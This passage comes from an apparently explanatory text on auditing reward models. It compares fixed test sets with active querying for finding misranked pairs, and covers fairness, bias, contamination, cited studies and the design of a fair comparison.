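An auditor can turn a confirmed error into a permanent test. If a search finds that a reward model overrates invented quotations, the auditor can write 200 pairs about other subjects, have a judge check them, and test every later version of the model on them. Brown and colleagues' driver's test for robots is reusable in the same way.

A fixed test set built from one model's errors is unfair to that model. Suppose two reward models each misrank 10 per cent of pairs, independently. On 100 errors found in the first model, the first scores 0 per cent and the second about 90 per cent, even though they are equally accurate. Selecting pairs on which the models disagree, then asking a judge which model is right, avoids favouring either one in advance. To compare many models, it would be fairer to use errors from several of them than from one.

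The auditor should also report these targeted pairs separately from the random ones. Adding 200 known errors to a random set of 1,000 pairs would make the combined error rate useless as an estimate for ordinary use. With separate results, the auditor can use the random pairs to estimate how common errors are and the targeted pairs to check whether a particular fault has returned.

Pairs used to retrain a reward model can't also test whether the retraining worked. Luo and colleagues retrained a reward model on 4,500 pairs chosen by disagreement and tested it on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark. The overall score rose from 0.568 to 0.599, with gains in the mathematics and ties categories, but focus fell by 5.4 points and safety by 1.6. A new search for large disagreements might have missed these losses. The researchers didn't compare the result with retraining on 4,500 random pairs, so the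 overall gain may not come from choosing pairs by disagreement.

Once the test cases are public, developers can train on them, and a high score may mean only that the model has learned those examples. Luo and colleagues rewrote their prompts to reduce this risk. A private test set stays useful longer, but other teams can't check results obtained with it.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Fixed test set | Active querying |
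|---|---|---|
| Cost | One set of verdicts serves every reward model | Each reward model needs new verdicts, and the search itself can be expensive |
| Coverage | Common errors in the sampled population; rare ones only in very large sets | Rare errors that the search can reach, with no assurance about the rest |
| Bias | Unbiased for its own population if the cases are a random sample; misleading if deployment differs | The raw error rate is far too high; weighting can correct it if every case had a known chance of selection |
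| Repeatability | The cases stay the same, so different teams can reproduce a score | Results can vary with the random seed, the helper model and the judge |
| Staleness | Loses value as developers train on it and policies change | Each search produces new cases, but saved cases age like any other test set |

No published study appears to compare active querying with a fixed test set using the same number of human labels on one language reward model. Luo and colleagues come close. They compared active and random selection with equal numbers of verdicts, but the verdicts came from a language model, and the study measured how stable a ranking was. Bukharin and colleagues showed people equal numbers of cases from several searches, but did not include a fixed test set.

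A fair comparison would give each approach the same number of human verdicts, such as 1,000, including those used to confirm suspected errors. Researchers would count distinct errors and biases rather than individual cases, so 50 versions of one exploit would count once. They would also need a much larger random sample with human labels to check how close each approach's estimate came to the true error rate.
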